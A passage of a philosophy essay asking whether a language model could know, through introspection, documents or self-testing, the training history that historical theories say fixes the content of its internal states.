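A system might try to discover its past just by thinking, reasoning that only states with a history of selection have content, that it is thinking about water, and that it must therefore have such a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) discusses arguments of this form, usually as an objection to externalism, since it seems absurd that anyone could learn about the outside world this way.

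The argument's main weakness is its premise that the system is thinking. Dretske, who accepts that thoughts need a suitable history, argues that introspection shows us what we think but not that we think it. On a historical theory, Swamp LLM could produce the words of the same argument without having any thoughts.

### Could a model know the facts that fix its content?

A model could know quite a lot about its past. It could learn who developed it and what kinds of reward they used by reading documents. With some extra tuning, it could report roughly when it learned something. If it had the right tools and access to its own weights, it could run an ancestry test on itself, much as a person can take a DNA test.

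Whether a system can know the historical facts that fix its content depends on the theory of content. On theories that trace names through chains of communication, these facts are easy to learn. A model can find out from ordinary documents that people wrote its training text and that they used "Aristotle" for the philosopher. Most people know little more than this about how the name reached them.

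Theories of selection require knowing which past effects explain why a state is still there, and this is much harder to find out. For example, suppose a state R leads a model to write a binary search. To find out what R represents, the model would need to know whether R succeeded in training because it matched the order of lists or because it matched programmers' opinions about that order. Neither an ancestry test nor a report of when the model learned about sorting addresses this question. Even a complete copy of the training data might not settle it, because the model would still need to know how R contributed to success on that data.

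Documents could help a model learn about its own history. If it learned that automatic checks had rewarded its programs, it could reasonably guess that R was kept for matching the order of lists. To be more confident, it would need evidence from earlier checkpoints, which a finished model doesn't contain. It could read a report of tests on them, or run the tests itself if someone gave it the files, but either way it would learn about R as an outside investigator does. For the tap and bicycle networks, whose training logs could be identical, only a note about where the numbers came from would reveal the difference.

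This brings back Davidson's problem about self-knowledge. Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* argues that we could not know our own minds if relations to other things determined what our thoughts are about. Dretske's telephone example suggests a reply. Clyde hears that the caller is going on vacation, even though he cannot tell by listening that the caller is Harold. Similarly, a system might know that it is thinking about Canberra without knowing which part of its past made Canberra the subject of that thought.

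This reply is more convincing for people than for current language models. It assumes that a system's reports of its states draw on those states, but Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models often answer questions about themselves from general knowledge of AI systems. A historical theorist can still hold that the models' states have content, because a system doesn't need to know where its states' content came from, just as people had thoughts about lions long before anyone had heard of natural selection.
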